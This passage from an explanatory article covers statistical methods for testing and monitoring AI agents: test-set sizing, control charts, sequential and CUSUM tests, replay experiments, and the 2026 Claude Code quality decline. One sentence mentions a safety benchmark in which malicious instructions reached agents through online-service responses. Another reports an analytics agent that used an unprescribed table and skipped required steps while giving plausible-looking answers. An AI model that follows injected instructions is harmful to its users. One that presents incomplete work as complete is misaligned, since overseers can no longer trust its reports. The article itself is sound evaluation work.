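3. Copy the closest runs and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the total probability stays the same.
4. Continue to the next checkpoint and repeat.
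5. At the end, add up the weights of the runs that failed.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the principle as replacing one very small probability with a product of larger ones. For example, if a failure requires three steps, and each has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened, its probability is 1 in 1,000. A few hundred runs at each step can measure the three chances separately. Wang and colleagues estimate that a closely related method would need about 100,000 samples, instead of ten million, for their 1-in-100,000 failure.

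A test on a real language model showed a much smaller gain. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small story-writing model would produce a toxic story from a harmless opening. Ordinary sampling put the probability at 1.24 in 100,000. Over 40 repetitions, the three best versions of their splitting method gave averages within 5% of that figure. The agreement was partly luck, because the ordinary sampling figure comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples. Single estimates varied by more than the probability itself. Two of these versions were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and the third was no better.

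The score used to choose which runs to copy matters a great deal. When Liu and colleagues grouped the unfinished stories at random, splitting was only about a fifth as efficient as ordinary sampling. Their best versions used the model's internal activity to group the stories early on, which again requires access to the model. To split an agent's run, a company would also need to copy the half-finished ledger and every connected system at each checkpoint, and to score how near the run is to, say, a double payment long before the payment goes out.

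Neither of these experiments measured failures in complete agent runs. Khurdi concludes that testing beforehand can't certify agents that change records, and recommends a check on every run when a change becomes final. To catch double payments, the accounting system could compare each payment with earlier ones before sending it. The company can test that check by entering duplicate payments, without waiting for the agent to make one.

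### A complete plan for the month-end close

Suppose the company wants to estimate its agent's success rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. It has 24 saved closes, 20 ordinary and 4 complicated, and the agent passed 20 of the 24 when they were live.

At a success rate of 83%, the total variance of a single result is 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.139. The company doesn't know how much of this comes from differences between closes, so it assumes the same proportions as in GPT-5.4's results on Thinkingbox. That gives a between-task variance of 0.079 and a within-task variance of 0.060. It estimates that building and checking a new close costs as much as five runs.

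| Runs per close | Closes needed | Total runs | Total cost, in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 87 | 522 |
| 2 | 68 | 136 | 476 |
| 3 | 62 | 186 | 496 |
| 5 | 57 | 285 | 570 |

The total cost treats every close as new, since the saved ones also need preparation and checking. Two runs per close is the cheapest choice. The company rounds the set up to 72 closes by building two variants of each saved month. It makes some ordinary months complicated, for example by adding a new bank account, so that the set has 52 ordinary closes and 20 complicated ones. Running each close twice gives 144 runs.

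With the two types weighted by their real frequency, the standard error is about 3.8 points, so the 95% margin is about 7 points either way. A result of 83% would put the true success rate at roughly 76% to 91%. A year of live runs with 10 passes in 12 would give a Wilson interval from 55% to 95%.

The margin is too narrow if variants of the same month tend to pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the 72 closes would be equivalent to only 45 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 9 points. Building variants from more months, perhaps taken from a sister company with similar books, would reduce this effect.

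The same set can serve as an acceptance test for a new version of the agent that the company expects to be much better. To show that the new version succeeds at least 90% of the time, the company randomly picks 51 ordinary closes and 10 complicated ones, to match the real mix, and runs the new version once on each. It passes if it fails no more than two of the 61. A version with a true success rate of 98% would pass about 88% of the time. The developers shouldn't see any of the 72 closes beforehand, so they need a few others to practise on.

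The set is too small to reliably detect very rare failures. If none of the 144 runs contains a double payment, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% by the rule of three, and a failure that occurs in 1 of 1,000 runs would have only a 13% chance of appearing in the set. The company can keep the set current by adding each new month's close after an accountant has checked it, and by dropping the oldest months when the software or the bank's formats change.

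## Watching the series month by month

A test set measures the agent before it is deployed. After that, the company gets one real close a month and wants to notice a decline before the year is over. Repeating a significance test after every close produces more false alarms than the stated 5%, because every test is another chance for bad luck to look like a decline.

Suppose the company takes 92% as the agent's exact success rate. After each monthly close, it counts the failures since January and raises an alarm if an unchanged agent would have had less than a 5% chance of failing at least that often. The alarm is raised for two failures in the first four months, three in the first ten or four in the whole year. A single test in December would give an unchanged agent a false alarm in 1.4% of years, while testing every month would give one in 6.6%. Both figures are low only because small counts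 make the test conservative. With larger samples, ten tests at the 5% level, each using all the data so far, give a false alarm about 19% of the time, and if the testing never stops, a false alarm is eventually certain.

If the company demands stronger evidence before raising an alarm, it will take longer to notice a real decline. Every monitoring method has this trade-off, though some use more of the information in each result than others.

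### Control charts

Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality inspection at the American manufacturer Western Electric, drew the first control chart in 1924. He separated routine variation, which comes from many small causes that are always present, from variation with an assignable cause, which somebody can find and remove. A factory that adjusts its machines after every routine fluctuation wastes effort and can make its products more variable. Shewhart's chart therefore has limits three standard deviations on either side of the average, and the factory investigates only when a point falls outside them.

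For a success rate p measured over n runs, the limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With one point a year, n is 12 and the limits for a 92% agent are 68% and 116%. No score can reach the upper limit. A score of 8 successes or fewer falls below the lower limit and triggers an alarm. An unchanged agent would trigger it in 1.4% of years, about ten times as often as the bell curve implies. An agent that had fallen to 75% would trigger it in only 35% of years, so detecting the drop would take almost three years on average.

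Plotting each month separately is worse. With n = 1, the lower limit is 9% and a failed close counts as 0%, so every failure triggers an alarm. If the baseline were 83%, the lower limit would be below zero and no number of failures would trigger one. The chart switches from one absurd rule to the other at a baseline of exactly 90%.

### Adding up the evidence

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed during the Second World War for inspecting factory output, uses each result as it arrives. It compares two hypotheses, here a true success rate of 92% (11/12) and one of 75% (9/12). After each close the company updates the likelihood ratio between them. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running sum:

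- A failure has a probability of 25% under the second hypothesis and 8.3% under the first. It is three times as probable after a decline, so it adds ln 3 = 1.10.
- A success has a probability of 75% under the second hypothesis and 91.7% under the first, so it adds ln(0.75/0.917) = −0.20.

The company keeps collecting results until the sum reaches either the alarm line, ln((1 − β)/α), or the lower line, ln(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the false-alarm rate the company will accept and β is the chance of missing the decline. With 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the lines are at 2.77 and −1.56.

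After nine successes and three failures, the sum is 3 × 1.099 − 9 × 0.201 = 1.49, below the alarm line. The likelihood ratio is e^1.49, or 4.4 in favour of the decline. This is higher than the 1.9 found earlier for the best-fitting pair of rates because Wald's test treats the 92% as known and ignores the noise in year one's count.

If the three failures come in the first three months, however, the sum reaches 3.30 in March and crosses the line. If the company had kept counting through the next nine successes, the sum would have fallen to 1.49. The March alarm is still valid, because the 5% already includes agents that start with a run of bad luck.

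Wald's test usually finishes sooner than a test of fixed size. By his approximation, it needs about 15 runs on average to separate 92% from 75%, while a fixed test with the same error rates needs 25. Live runs still come only once a month, but the company can also use the test on replays of saved closes and stop as soon as the sum crosses a line.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, applies the same idea to teams that retest an agent whenever they change its instructions, tools or model. His software returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, and a record that ends at 1.49 would naturally be inconclusive. The method is meant to reduce the cost of testing. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a 10-point fall with 5% false alarms and 10% misses takes about 100 runs per scenario. One check of 50 scenarios therefore takes 5,000 runs and costs $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run.

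His experiments covered five models and three scenarios, and sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%. Elsewhere in the paper he puts the usual reduction at about half, which is closer to what Wald's formula gives for the bookkeeping agent. The reduction can be much larger when the agent is far from the borderline, because an agent that fails every run reaches the alarm line in three. The experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents a run, so each run was a much smaller job than a month-end close.

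Bhardwaj also condenses the record of each run, including which tools the agent called, into a "behavioral fingerprint". Comparing fingerprints detected changes 86% of the time in a setting where pass-or-fail results detected none. A changed fingerprint means the agent works differently, but it may work just as well.

### Restarting at zero

Wald's test is better suited to checking whether the agent is already worse than to detecting a decline that could begin at any time. After eight successes in a row the sum is −1.61, below the lower line, so the test ends in August with the conclusion that nothing is wrong. It therefore misses the failures in October, November and December. If the company continued past the lower line, those three failures would first have to offset the earlier successes.

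The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, removes this problem. Steiner (2000) traces it to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on industrial production, and notes that it is particularly good at detecting small changes that persist. It adds the same amounts as Wald's test but never lets the sum fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + 1.10 for a failure or − 0.20 for a success)

A long run of successes therefore leaves the sum at zero, and the next failure raises it to 1.10. With the alarm line still at 2.77, three failures within five months trigger an alarm, since 3 × 1.099 − 2 × 0.201 = 2.89. A third success among them would leave the sum at 2.69, just below the line. Four failures within twelve months also trigger an alarm.

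The 5% and 20% no longer apply, because a chart that keeps restarting will give a false alarm sooner or later. Its users instead measure the average time to an alarm, with and without a decline.

| Alarm line | Quickest pattern with a success in it | Average wait for a false alarm at 92% | Average wait for an alarm at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.80 | Two failures within three months | 6 years | 12 months |
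| 2.77 | Three failures within five months | 19 years | 19 months |

If the company lowers the line to 1.80, it will detect the decline about seven months sooner but get false alarms three times as often. The better line depends on how much a bad set of accounts and an unnecessary investigation would each cost the company. If the company watches many agents at once, it will get false alarms from each of them.

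These waits assume that the true baseline is 92%, which twelve closes can't establish. If the true rate has been 83% all along, the chart with the 2.77 line gives an alarm every 40 months on average even though nothing has changed. A replay test, as described in the previous section, gives a much better baseline than the first year's live results.

The chart also distinguishes between years with the same total. Three failures can fall among twelve closes in 220 ways, and 52 of them put all three within five months. If the sum began the year at zero, the company would get an alarm in those years and none in the other 168, although every one of them ends with 9 successes in 12. The order matters because a company watching for a decline suspects that the rate changed partway through the year, and failures bunched together are better evidence of that than the same number spread out. If the true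 rate were constant all year, the order would carry no information.

Even the better charts are slow to detect a problem when failures are rare. *Debate*, a comparison of methods for monitoring surgeons, reports simulations of a CUSUM chart that adjusts for each patient's expected risk. When the death rate was 2% instead of the expected 1%, only 15% of the charts were above the limit at the 100th patient and 32% at the 200th. Six deaths in a row put every chart above the limit.

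### Tests that remain valid at every look

Another solution is to use a test whose false-alarm rate holds no matter how often someone checks it or when they stop. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid and usually construct them as a series of bets.

Suppose the company starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each monthly close that the agent has got worse. A failure multiplies its money by 3 and a success multiplies it by 9/11. If the true success rate is 11/12, the average multiplier is (1/12 × 3) + (11/12 × 9/11) = 1, so the game is fair and the company can't expect to gain money. A theorem by Jean Ville says that in a fair game the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check every month indefinitely and raise an alarm if its money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

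The multipliers are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test, and the logarithm of the money is Wald's running sum. The alarm line is 20 times the stake (a logarithm of 3.00) instead of Wald's 16 times (2.77) because the betting test has no lower line at which to stop. Three failures in the first three months turn $1 into $27, which is enough for an alarm. Nine successes and three failures leave $4.44, which is too little for one.

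Li's grader-monitoring system uses this method. It doesn't need an exact alternative such as 75%, because it sets the size of each bet from the results so far. The rolling z-test lacks this protection against false alarms. It gave them on 75% of unchanged streams, and on streams that did change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on separate data. It stayed within its false-alarm limit but caught one real change to a more lenient grader only 8% of the time.

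The guarantee makes detection slower. In one of Li's tests, quality fell on a single topic within a stream of responses, and the median detection took 327 items even when the best grader scored every one. At one close a month, 327 results would take about 27 years. The bookkeeping agent's money would also shrink during good years, as Wald's sum does, so a late decline would take longer to show. For a long monthly series, the CUSUM may be the better choice, despite its occasional false alarms.

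### A cluster of surgical deaths

Surgeons face the same problem with far more at stake. *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures* (de Leval, Francois and colleagues, 1994) covers 104 operations that de Leval performed on newborns between 1987 and 1993. Each operation switched the baby's two main arteries, which were connected to the wrong sides of the heart.

One of the first 52 patients died, then seven of the next 16, then one of the last 36. If the true death rate had been 5% throughout, the chance of seven deaths in a given set of 16 operations would have been about 6 in a million. Because those 16 patients were picked out after the deaths, that chance should be multiplied by 89, the number of runs of 16 consecutive patients in the series. The result is still only about 1 in 2,000.

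The surgeon had no monitoring chart at the time and acted on his own sense that something was wrong. After patient 55 died, and again after patient 64, he visited a hospital with a low death rate. After patient 68 he retrained, copying every detail of another surgeon's procedure.

De Leval and colleagues then worked out when a chart would have given a warning. They called the chart a CUSUM, but it was closer to Wald's test because it restarted only when the surgeon changed his methods. It compared a death rate of 2% with one of 5`%, so each death added 0.92 and each survival subtracted 0.03. The sum would have crossed the first line, set for 20% false alarms, at patient 59. It would have crossed the second, set at 2.94 for 5% false alarms, at patient 64, when it rose from 2.78 to 3.69. A chart that restarted whenever it fell to zero would have crossed the second line by patient 63, because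 the good results among the first 52 patients could not have pulled it below zero.

A second chart also counted near misses, defined as operations where the baby had to go back on the heart-lung machine after coming off it. With target rates of 5% and 10%, this chart would have crossed its first line at patient 49, before the cluster of deaths began, and its second at patient 59. Four more babies in the cluster died after that. The targets and the definition of a near miss were chosen with the deaths already known, so a chart set up in 1987 might have been slower. But near misses are more frequent than deaths, so counting them gives an earlier warning if the same problem causes both. In bookkeeping, a near miss would be a close that passed only after the agent had undone and redone some of its entries.

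The paper also shows how much an estimate depends on the period it covers. A surgeon speaking to the parents of patient 65 could truthfully have said that 4 of his last 10 patients had died (40%), or 6 of his last 64 (9%). An exponentially weighted average is a compromise that gives each earlier result less weight than the next. Reducing the weight by 5% per patient would have given an estimate of 21%, and reducing it by 20% would have given 48%. The right reduction depends on how quickly one thinks the surgeon's performance can change, so the data don't determine it.

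The cause was harder to find than the cluster. After his visits the surgeon used the drug phenoxybenzamine less, and the later analysis suggested that the drug had protected his patients. That change seemed to account for about half the extra risk in the middle third of the series, and none of the other recorded factors explained the rest.

### A daily tracker of Claude Code

MarginLab runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software problems, every day and publishes the pass rate. According to a Hacker News discussion in late January 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant fall of about 4% over the past month. Many users took this to confirm that the agent had got worse.

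One reader objected that the tracker's daily threshold of ±14.0% was too wide to be of any use. MarginLab's developers agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and pointed to the weekly figures. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, which describes a later edition of the tracker, gives thresholds of ±13.8 points for a day's 50 runs, ±4.8 for a week's 350 and ±2.3 for 1,400 runs.

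A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team then confirmed a fault in the harness, the program around the model. The fault began on 26 January, and the company rolled it back on 28 January. MarginLab could catch such a fault because it runs its tasks through Claude Code. A tracker that sent its tasks directly to the model would have missed it. Such a tracker would also have missed the three later problems described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, because those problems did not affect direct access to the model.

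The fault was too short to explain the monthly fall. If it affected three days out of thirty, the pass rate on those days would have had to drop by 40 points to lower the month's average by 4. A drop that large would have been obvious even with a daily threshold of 14 points. A 10-point drop on those days would have lowered the monthly average by only one point, and would probably have stayed within the daily noise.

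The rest of the fall could have been noise or had a longer-lasting cause. If the January tracker also had about 1,400 runs a month, 4 points is well beyond the 2.3-point threshold. But that threshold assumes independent runs, and the 50 runs on each day share the same server load and software version. By the design-effect formula, a correlation of only 0.05 between runs on the same day would raise the threshold to 4.3 points, and the fall would no longer be significant. Readers were also checking a monthly figure that changed every day, which adds false alarms as Li's rolling test does.

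A co-creator of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five repeats would give 1,500 runs a day, roughly what the tracker collects in a month. MarginLab's developers say their 50 daily runs cost $100 to $150 at Anthropic's usage-based prices, so the larger test would cost at least $3,000 a day.

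## What a known mechanism adds to a weak count

Few companies can do hundreds of test runs a day, but many know something that the monthly count leaves out, such as what changed shortly before the failures began. A known mechanism is an identified change and an explanation of how it would cause particular failures. When a company has one, three failed closes can be much stronger evidence than they would be on their own.

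### When a mechanism counts as known

Suppose the agent starts each close by importing a file from the company's bank. In January of year two, before that year's first close, the bank changed the file's format. The old file listed refunds as negative payments, and the new one puts them in a separate column. The agent's import step reads only the payments column, so it misses the refunds and the balances don't match.

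The company can identify and date this change, which came before the failures. Someone can check each step from the new format to a failed close separately. Under this explanation, closes with refunds should fail at the import step, while the others should pass about as often as before. If the agent imports refunds from the new file correctly, the explanation is wrong.

"The model seems lazier" is only a guess. It doesn't specify what changed or when, so it would fit a failure at any step in any month. To turn it into a mechanism, the company would need evidence of a specific change, such as the provider reducing the model's default amount of reasoning on a certain date. The company would then expect the agent to check fewer entries per close from that date on, and could look in the logs to see whether it does.

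Epidemiologists have long used similar requirements. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill's nine criteria for causation include temporality (a cause comes before its effect) and specificity (the effect points to one main cause). *Protocol*, a plan for a review of research on face masks, lists the criteria.

### From the count to a probability

A known mechanism raises the company's prior probability of a decline. If the company has only a vague suspicion, the prior might be 5%. If a programmer has read the import code and seen that it ignores the new column, 50% would be a cautious prior.

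If the company knows from many earlier runs that the baseline is 92%, a result of 9 out of 12 is 4.4 times as likely at a true rate of 75% as at the baseline, the same ratio that Wald's test gave. No other rate gives a higher ratio, because 75% is exactly what the company observed. A 5% prior probability of a decline is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4.4 gives 4.4 to 19, or a 19% probability. A 50% prior is even odds, which become 4.4 to 1, or 82%. The same three failures leave a decline unlikely with the 5% prior but probable with the 50% prior, and nearly all of that difference comes from what the company knew beforehand.

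The mechanism also predicts how large the fall should be. If about two months in twelve contain refunds, and those closes always fail, the success rate should drop to around 75%. If four months contain them, the rate should drop to around 60%, and nine successes would be more than the mechanism predicts.

| Success rate predicted after the change | Likelihood ratio against 92% | A 5% prior becomes | A 50% prior becomes |
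|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.0 | 13% | 75% |
| 75% | 4.4 | 19% | 82% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 11% | 71% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 1% | 18% |
| Any rate from 0 to 92%, equally weighted | 1.4 | 7% | 59% |

The nine successes are evidence against a mechanism that would break most closes. The last row covers someone who claims only that the agent got worse. That claim is hard to refute, but the three failures add almost no support for it.

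With only year one's twelve closes as a baseline, the ratio is at most the 1.9 found earlier. At 1.9, a 5% prior rises to 9% and a 50% prior to 65%.

### Where the failures occur

Where each run failed can be far more informative than the number of failures. Suppose earlier tests showed that one in ten of the agent's failures occurred at the import step. If nothing has changed, the chance that all three of year two's failures occur there is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If the new file format caused all three, they were certain to occur at that step. The location of the failures alone can therefore favour the file format explanation over no change by up to 1,000 to 1.

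A more realistic ratio is lower, because some failures would have happened anyway. An agent whose success rate fell from 92% to 75% fails three times as often as before, so about a third of its failures now come from the old causes, and only a tenth of those occur at the import step. If the mechanism caused the drop, about 70% of all failures should occur there (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/10).

| Failures at the import step | Chance with the mechanism | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio | Ratio including the count | A 5% prior becomes |
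|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 34% | 0.1% | 343 | 1,521 | 99% |
| 2 of 3 | 44% | 2.7% | 16 | 72 | 79% |
| 1 of 3 | 19% | 24% | 0.8 | 3.5 | 15% |
| 0 of 3 | 2.7% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1% |

The company can multiply the two ratios because the ratio for location is conditional on the number of failures. If none of the failures occurred at the import step, the mechanism becomes less likely than it was before the year began, despite the lower pass count.

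These figures assume that, without the mechanism, where one failure occurs doesn't affect where the next one occurs. This is false if errors carry over in the ledger. For example, one bad import in March could leave a wrong balance that makes the April and May imports fail too. The three failures would then count as one coincidence with a 1 in 10 chance, and the largest possible ratio would fall from 1,000 to 10.

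The old share of one in ten is also an estimate. If it comes from only ten earlier failures, one of them at the import step, a flat prior gives a 1 in 91 chance that the next three all occur there, so the ratio can't exceed 91. That is still about twenty times as much evidence as the count provides.

Without a comparison of this kind, a cluster of failures can be meaningless. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) looked at how malicious instructions reached agents in a safety benchmark. Responses from online services were the route in 84.6% of the benchmark's classified tasks, so the fact that they carried 84.9% of the successful attacks doesn't suggest that this route is especially dangerous.

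### Reading the traces

A trace is the log of a run, with every tool call, its result and any error. The company can look for missing refunds in the traces of failed closes. It should check the successful ones too, because an agent may make the predicted error and still pass if it corrects the error later or the checker misses it.

Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, studied 300 traces from an agent that answers business questions at an online marketplace. In 30 finance runs with the more capable of two models, every final answer looked complete and plausible. But the traces showed that in 15 of those runs the agent had taken its figures from a table other than the prescribed one, and in 27 it had skipped a required breakdown. The evaluators also checked whether each run was valid before scoring it, so that a failed database login wouldn't look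 like bad judgement by the agent.

For the bookkeeping agent, errors at one step may be frequent enough to test. Suppose the import dropped entries in eight closes in year two and none in year one. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0007, compared with 0.30 for the failed closes. This would show that the import got worse, but the dropped entries may not have caused the three failed closes.

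### Replaying the failed months and reverting the change

To test that link, the company can rerun a failed month from the same starting ledger, sometimes with the bank's new file and sometimes with that file converted back to the old format, and keep everything else the same. If all four runs with the new file fail and all four with the old format pass, Fisher's one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The company can therefore learn more from eight replays than from two years of live closes, because the file format should make a large difference in a month chosen to reveal it.

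The reruns with the new file protect against regression to the mean. Without them, the company might credit the conversion for a pass that the agent would have managed with either format.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes a control of this kind in its scoring. It tests whether AI models can diagnose failed runs in the simulated back office of an online shop. Canale and Soulis restored the shop's database to its state before the step that the diagnosing model had chosen, replaced the agent's action with the model's correction, and let the original agent continue five times. They also ran five continuations that began with the agent's original action, which they called a placebo, and subtracted the placebo success rate from the success rate with the correction.

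If two things changed in the same month, such as the bank file and the AI model, the company should run all four combinations of old and new. The new model might handle the old file well and fail only on the new one. Reverting either change would then fix the problem, so testing only one change would miss that the other also contributed. The provider may have withdrawn the old model, in which case the company can't go back to it.

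Agents that keep notes between runs need extra care. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) simulated months of use and compared each change of model with a paired run that kept the same model. In some designs, replacing the model that maintains the agent's notes made the agent lose facts it had kept before. Switching back to the old model wouldn't restore notes the new one had overwritten, so the company would also need to restore the notes. Zhu and colleagues also found that the same wrong answer can need different repairs. They first gave the agent perfect retrieval from its own notes, then gave it the original passages that the notes should have captured. If only the passages help, the agent probably never wrote the fact down properly.

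A replay can differ from the original run even when the saved files are identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed program in place of the AI model and restored 24 saved states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random number sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final result was the same in every state, so comparing passes and failures would not have revealed the problem.

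The bookkeeping company should therefore compare a few unchanged replays with the original trace, checking the data each tool returned. It can't expect identical runs from a rented model, so it needs several replays on each side.

### Finding the step without a suspect

If the company has no mechanism in mind, it may ask another AI model to read the trace and name the step that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task in systems of several cooperating agents. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reports that the best accuracy on it is about 14% for the exact step. *FALAT* (2026) used a search that follows the dependencies between steps and reached 46.0% on algorithm-generated traces and 29.1% on hand-crafted ones. Shah also notes that the decision to take a harmful action usually occurs at a different step from the action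 itself.

A high score doesn't necessarily show that a method can diagnose failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) includes two sets of failures, from airline and retail customer-service tasks. Always naming the last step would match the official label 88% of the time in one set and 96% in the other.

The labels are often doubtful, since they come from people or models reading the trace afterwards. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked such labels by experiment. They restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and measured how often it then succeeded. They took the decisive step to be the point where the chance of success fell most. Four AI judges read the same traces and named the first mistake.

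Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the decisive step. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps they named. Two of the judges found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human engineer labelled some of the same traces, and the chance of success did not drop at 5 of the 10 steps tested from those labels.

The biggest drop in the chance of success usually came early, when the agent was still reading files and adopted a wrong idea about the problem. But in 30 of the 47 failures, the chance eroded over many steps, and no single step accounted for most of the loss. The measurement took an average of 331 restarts per failed run, and the team could reconstruct only 74% of the runs exactly. In simulations based on the measured curves, even the full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time.

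Canale and Soulis's results are more encouraging. The best of their 13 models raised the agent's success rate by 51 points over the placebo with a single corrected action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best diagnosers in their experiment, yet in the coding experiment it named the decisive step in only 3 of 47 failures. Two differences probably explain this. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated almost every time, while Shen and colleagues chose tasks that the agent sometimes solved. A repair can also work at a different step from the original mistake. For example, an agent that misread the refund policy early can still look it up again before paying.

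Other replay methods can mistake a lucky rerun for evidence that a step caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. If the agent would succeed in 20% of reruns anyway, five replacements that have no effect would still produce at least one success 67% of the time. When an AI judge identifies a step as the cause, a company should test that step with a controlled replay before accepting the judge's answer. Testing one step takes far fewer runs than searching the whole trace.

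### The Claude Code decline of March and April 2026

The complaints about Anthropic's coding agent in spring 2026 show how hard this can be when several mechanisms overlap. Techzine described the competing explanations before Anthropic published its own. Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model was reasoning less deeply. Some users pointed to lower benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests and differed little on the tests the sets shared. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code, attributed the recent changes mainly to product choices, including new default settings.

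In Anthropic's later account of the three causes mentioned earlier, one was a change made on 4 March. It had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that the agent felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default, and it reversed the change on 7 April. It had known about this mechanism from the start but misjudged how much the loss of intelligence would matter to users.

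The second cause was a bug introduced on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that the agent forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic attributes to the same bug because each deletion stopped the system from reusing stored text. A model doing less work would not obviously use up those limits faster, so this symptom pointed towards a software fault.

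The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. When they later gave the faulty code and related code to two models for review, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

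On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions and measured the effect of each on a wider range of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. If the drop was in a pass rate that fell from 80% to 77%, detecting it reliably by comparing separate runs would take about 2,900 runs with the instruction and 2,900 without it. Because the engineers tried many lines and several tests, the largest drop they found may overstate the true one, although chance alone is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in both models.

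Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined complaints looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or specific, reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible. A reproducible example helps because engineers can run it with and without a suspected change.

None of the three problems was active between 10 and 16 April, at least for users who had installed the fix. If they were the whole explanation, complaints about new sessions should have fallen in those days. Anthropic doesn't report whether they did, gives no daily figures, and doesn't estimate how much of the decline each change caused. There is strong evidence that the three faults were real, but weaker evidence that they account for everything users noticed.

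The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes the episode as part of a pattern in which apparent declines in a model often come from the surrounding software. Users also accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse in 2023, and OpenAI denied changing its models significantly after release. "The model got worse" is therefore a poor default explanation, even when users are right that something changed.

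### Causes invented after the fact

People who look hard for a mechanism nearly always find one. Suppose twenty things changed during the year, including suppliers, software versions and staff, and each affected one of ten steps at random. Whichever step the failures occurred at, there is an 88% chance that at least one change affected it and could be seen as a plausible cause.

The likelihood ratio for location shrinks for the same reason. If each of the ten steps used to have a tenth of the failures, the chance that all three occur at the same step is 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the import step specifically. The company can use the larger ratio only if it named the import step before looking at where the failures occurred.

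The company can still test such a cause on new evidence, as it can with periods chosen after seeing the results. Here, that evidence includes controlled replays and traces that nobody has read yet.

### A plausible mechanism that killed patients

Even a mechanism that experts proposed in advance can be wrong. Heart attacks often damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would prevent sudden deaths.

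The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief by randomly assigning heart-attack patients to a drug or a placebo. In April 1989, the investigators stopped the part of the trial that tested encainide and flecainide. By then, 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (quoted in Leefmann, 2021, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*). NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%).

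The drugs did suppress extra beats, so the first step of the mechanism was correct. The mistake was assuming that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. A company could make the same mistake by fixing the import step, seeing that refunds no longer go missing, and assuming that the closes will now pass. It should also check that complete closes pass.

CAST was large enough to reveal the error. A trial with twelve patients in each group would have averaged one death on the drugs and about 0.4 on placebo, and most trials that small would have missed the difference. Twelve monthly closes are just as unlikely to reveal a wrong mechanism, so the company needs replays as well as a good explanation.

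### The dispute over mechanisms in medicine

The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses the CAST trial to argue that doctors should generally trust comparative trials over reasoning from mechanisms, especially when the mechanism is complex and poorly understood. This is close to the usual position in evidence-based medicine, which, according to *The state of mechanistic research in the evidence‐based medicine era*, judges treatments by results such as deaths and quality of life, whatever the theory behind them. However, *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee’s position* quotes Howick's view that mechanistic reasoning can be strong evidence in certain well-defined cases.

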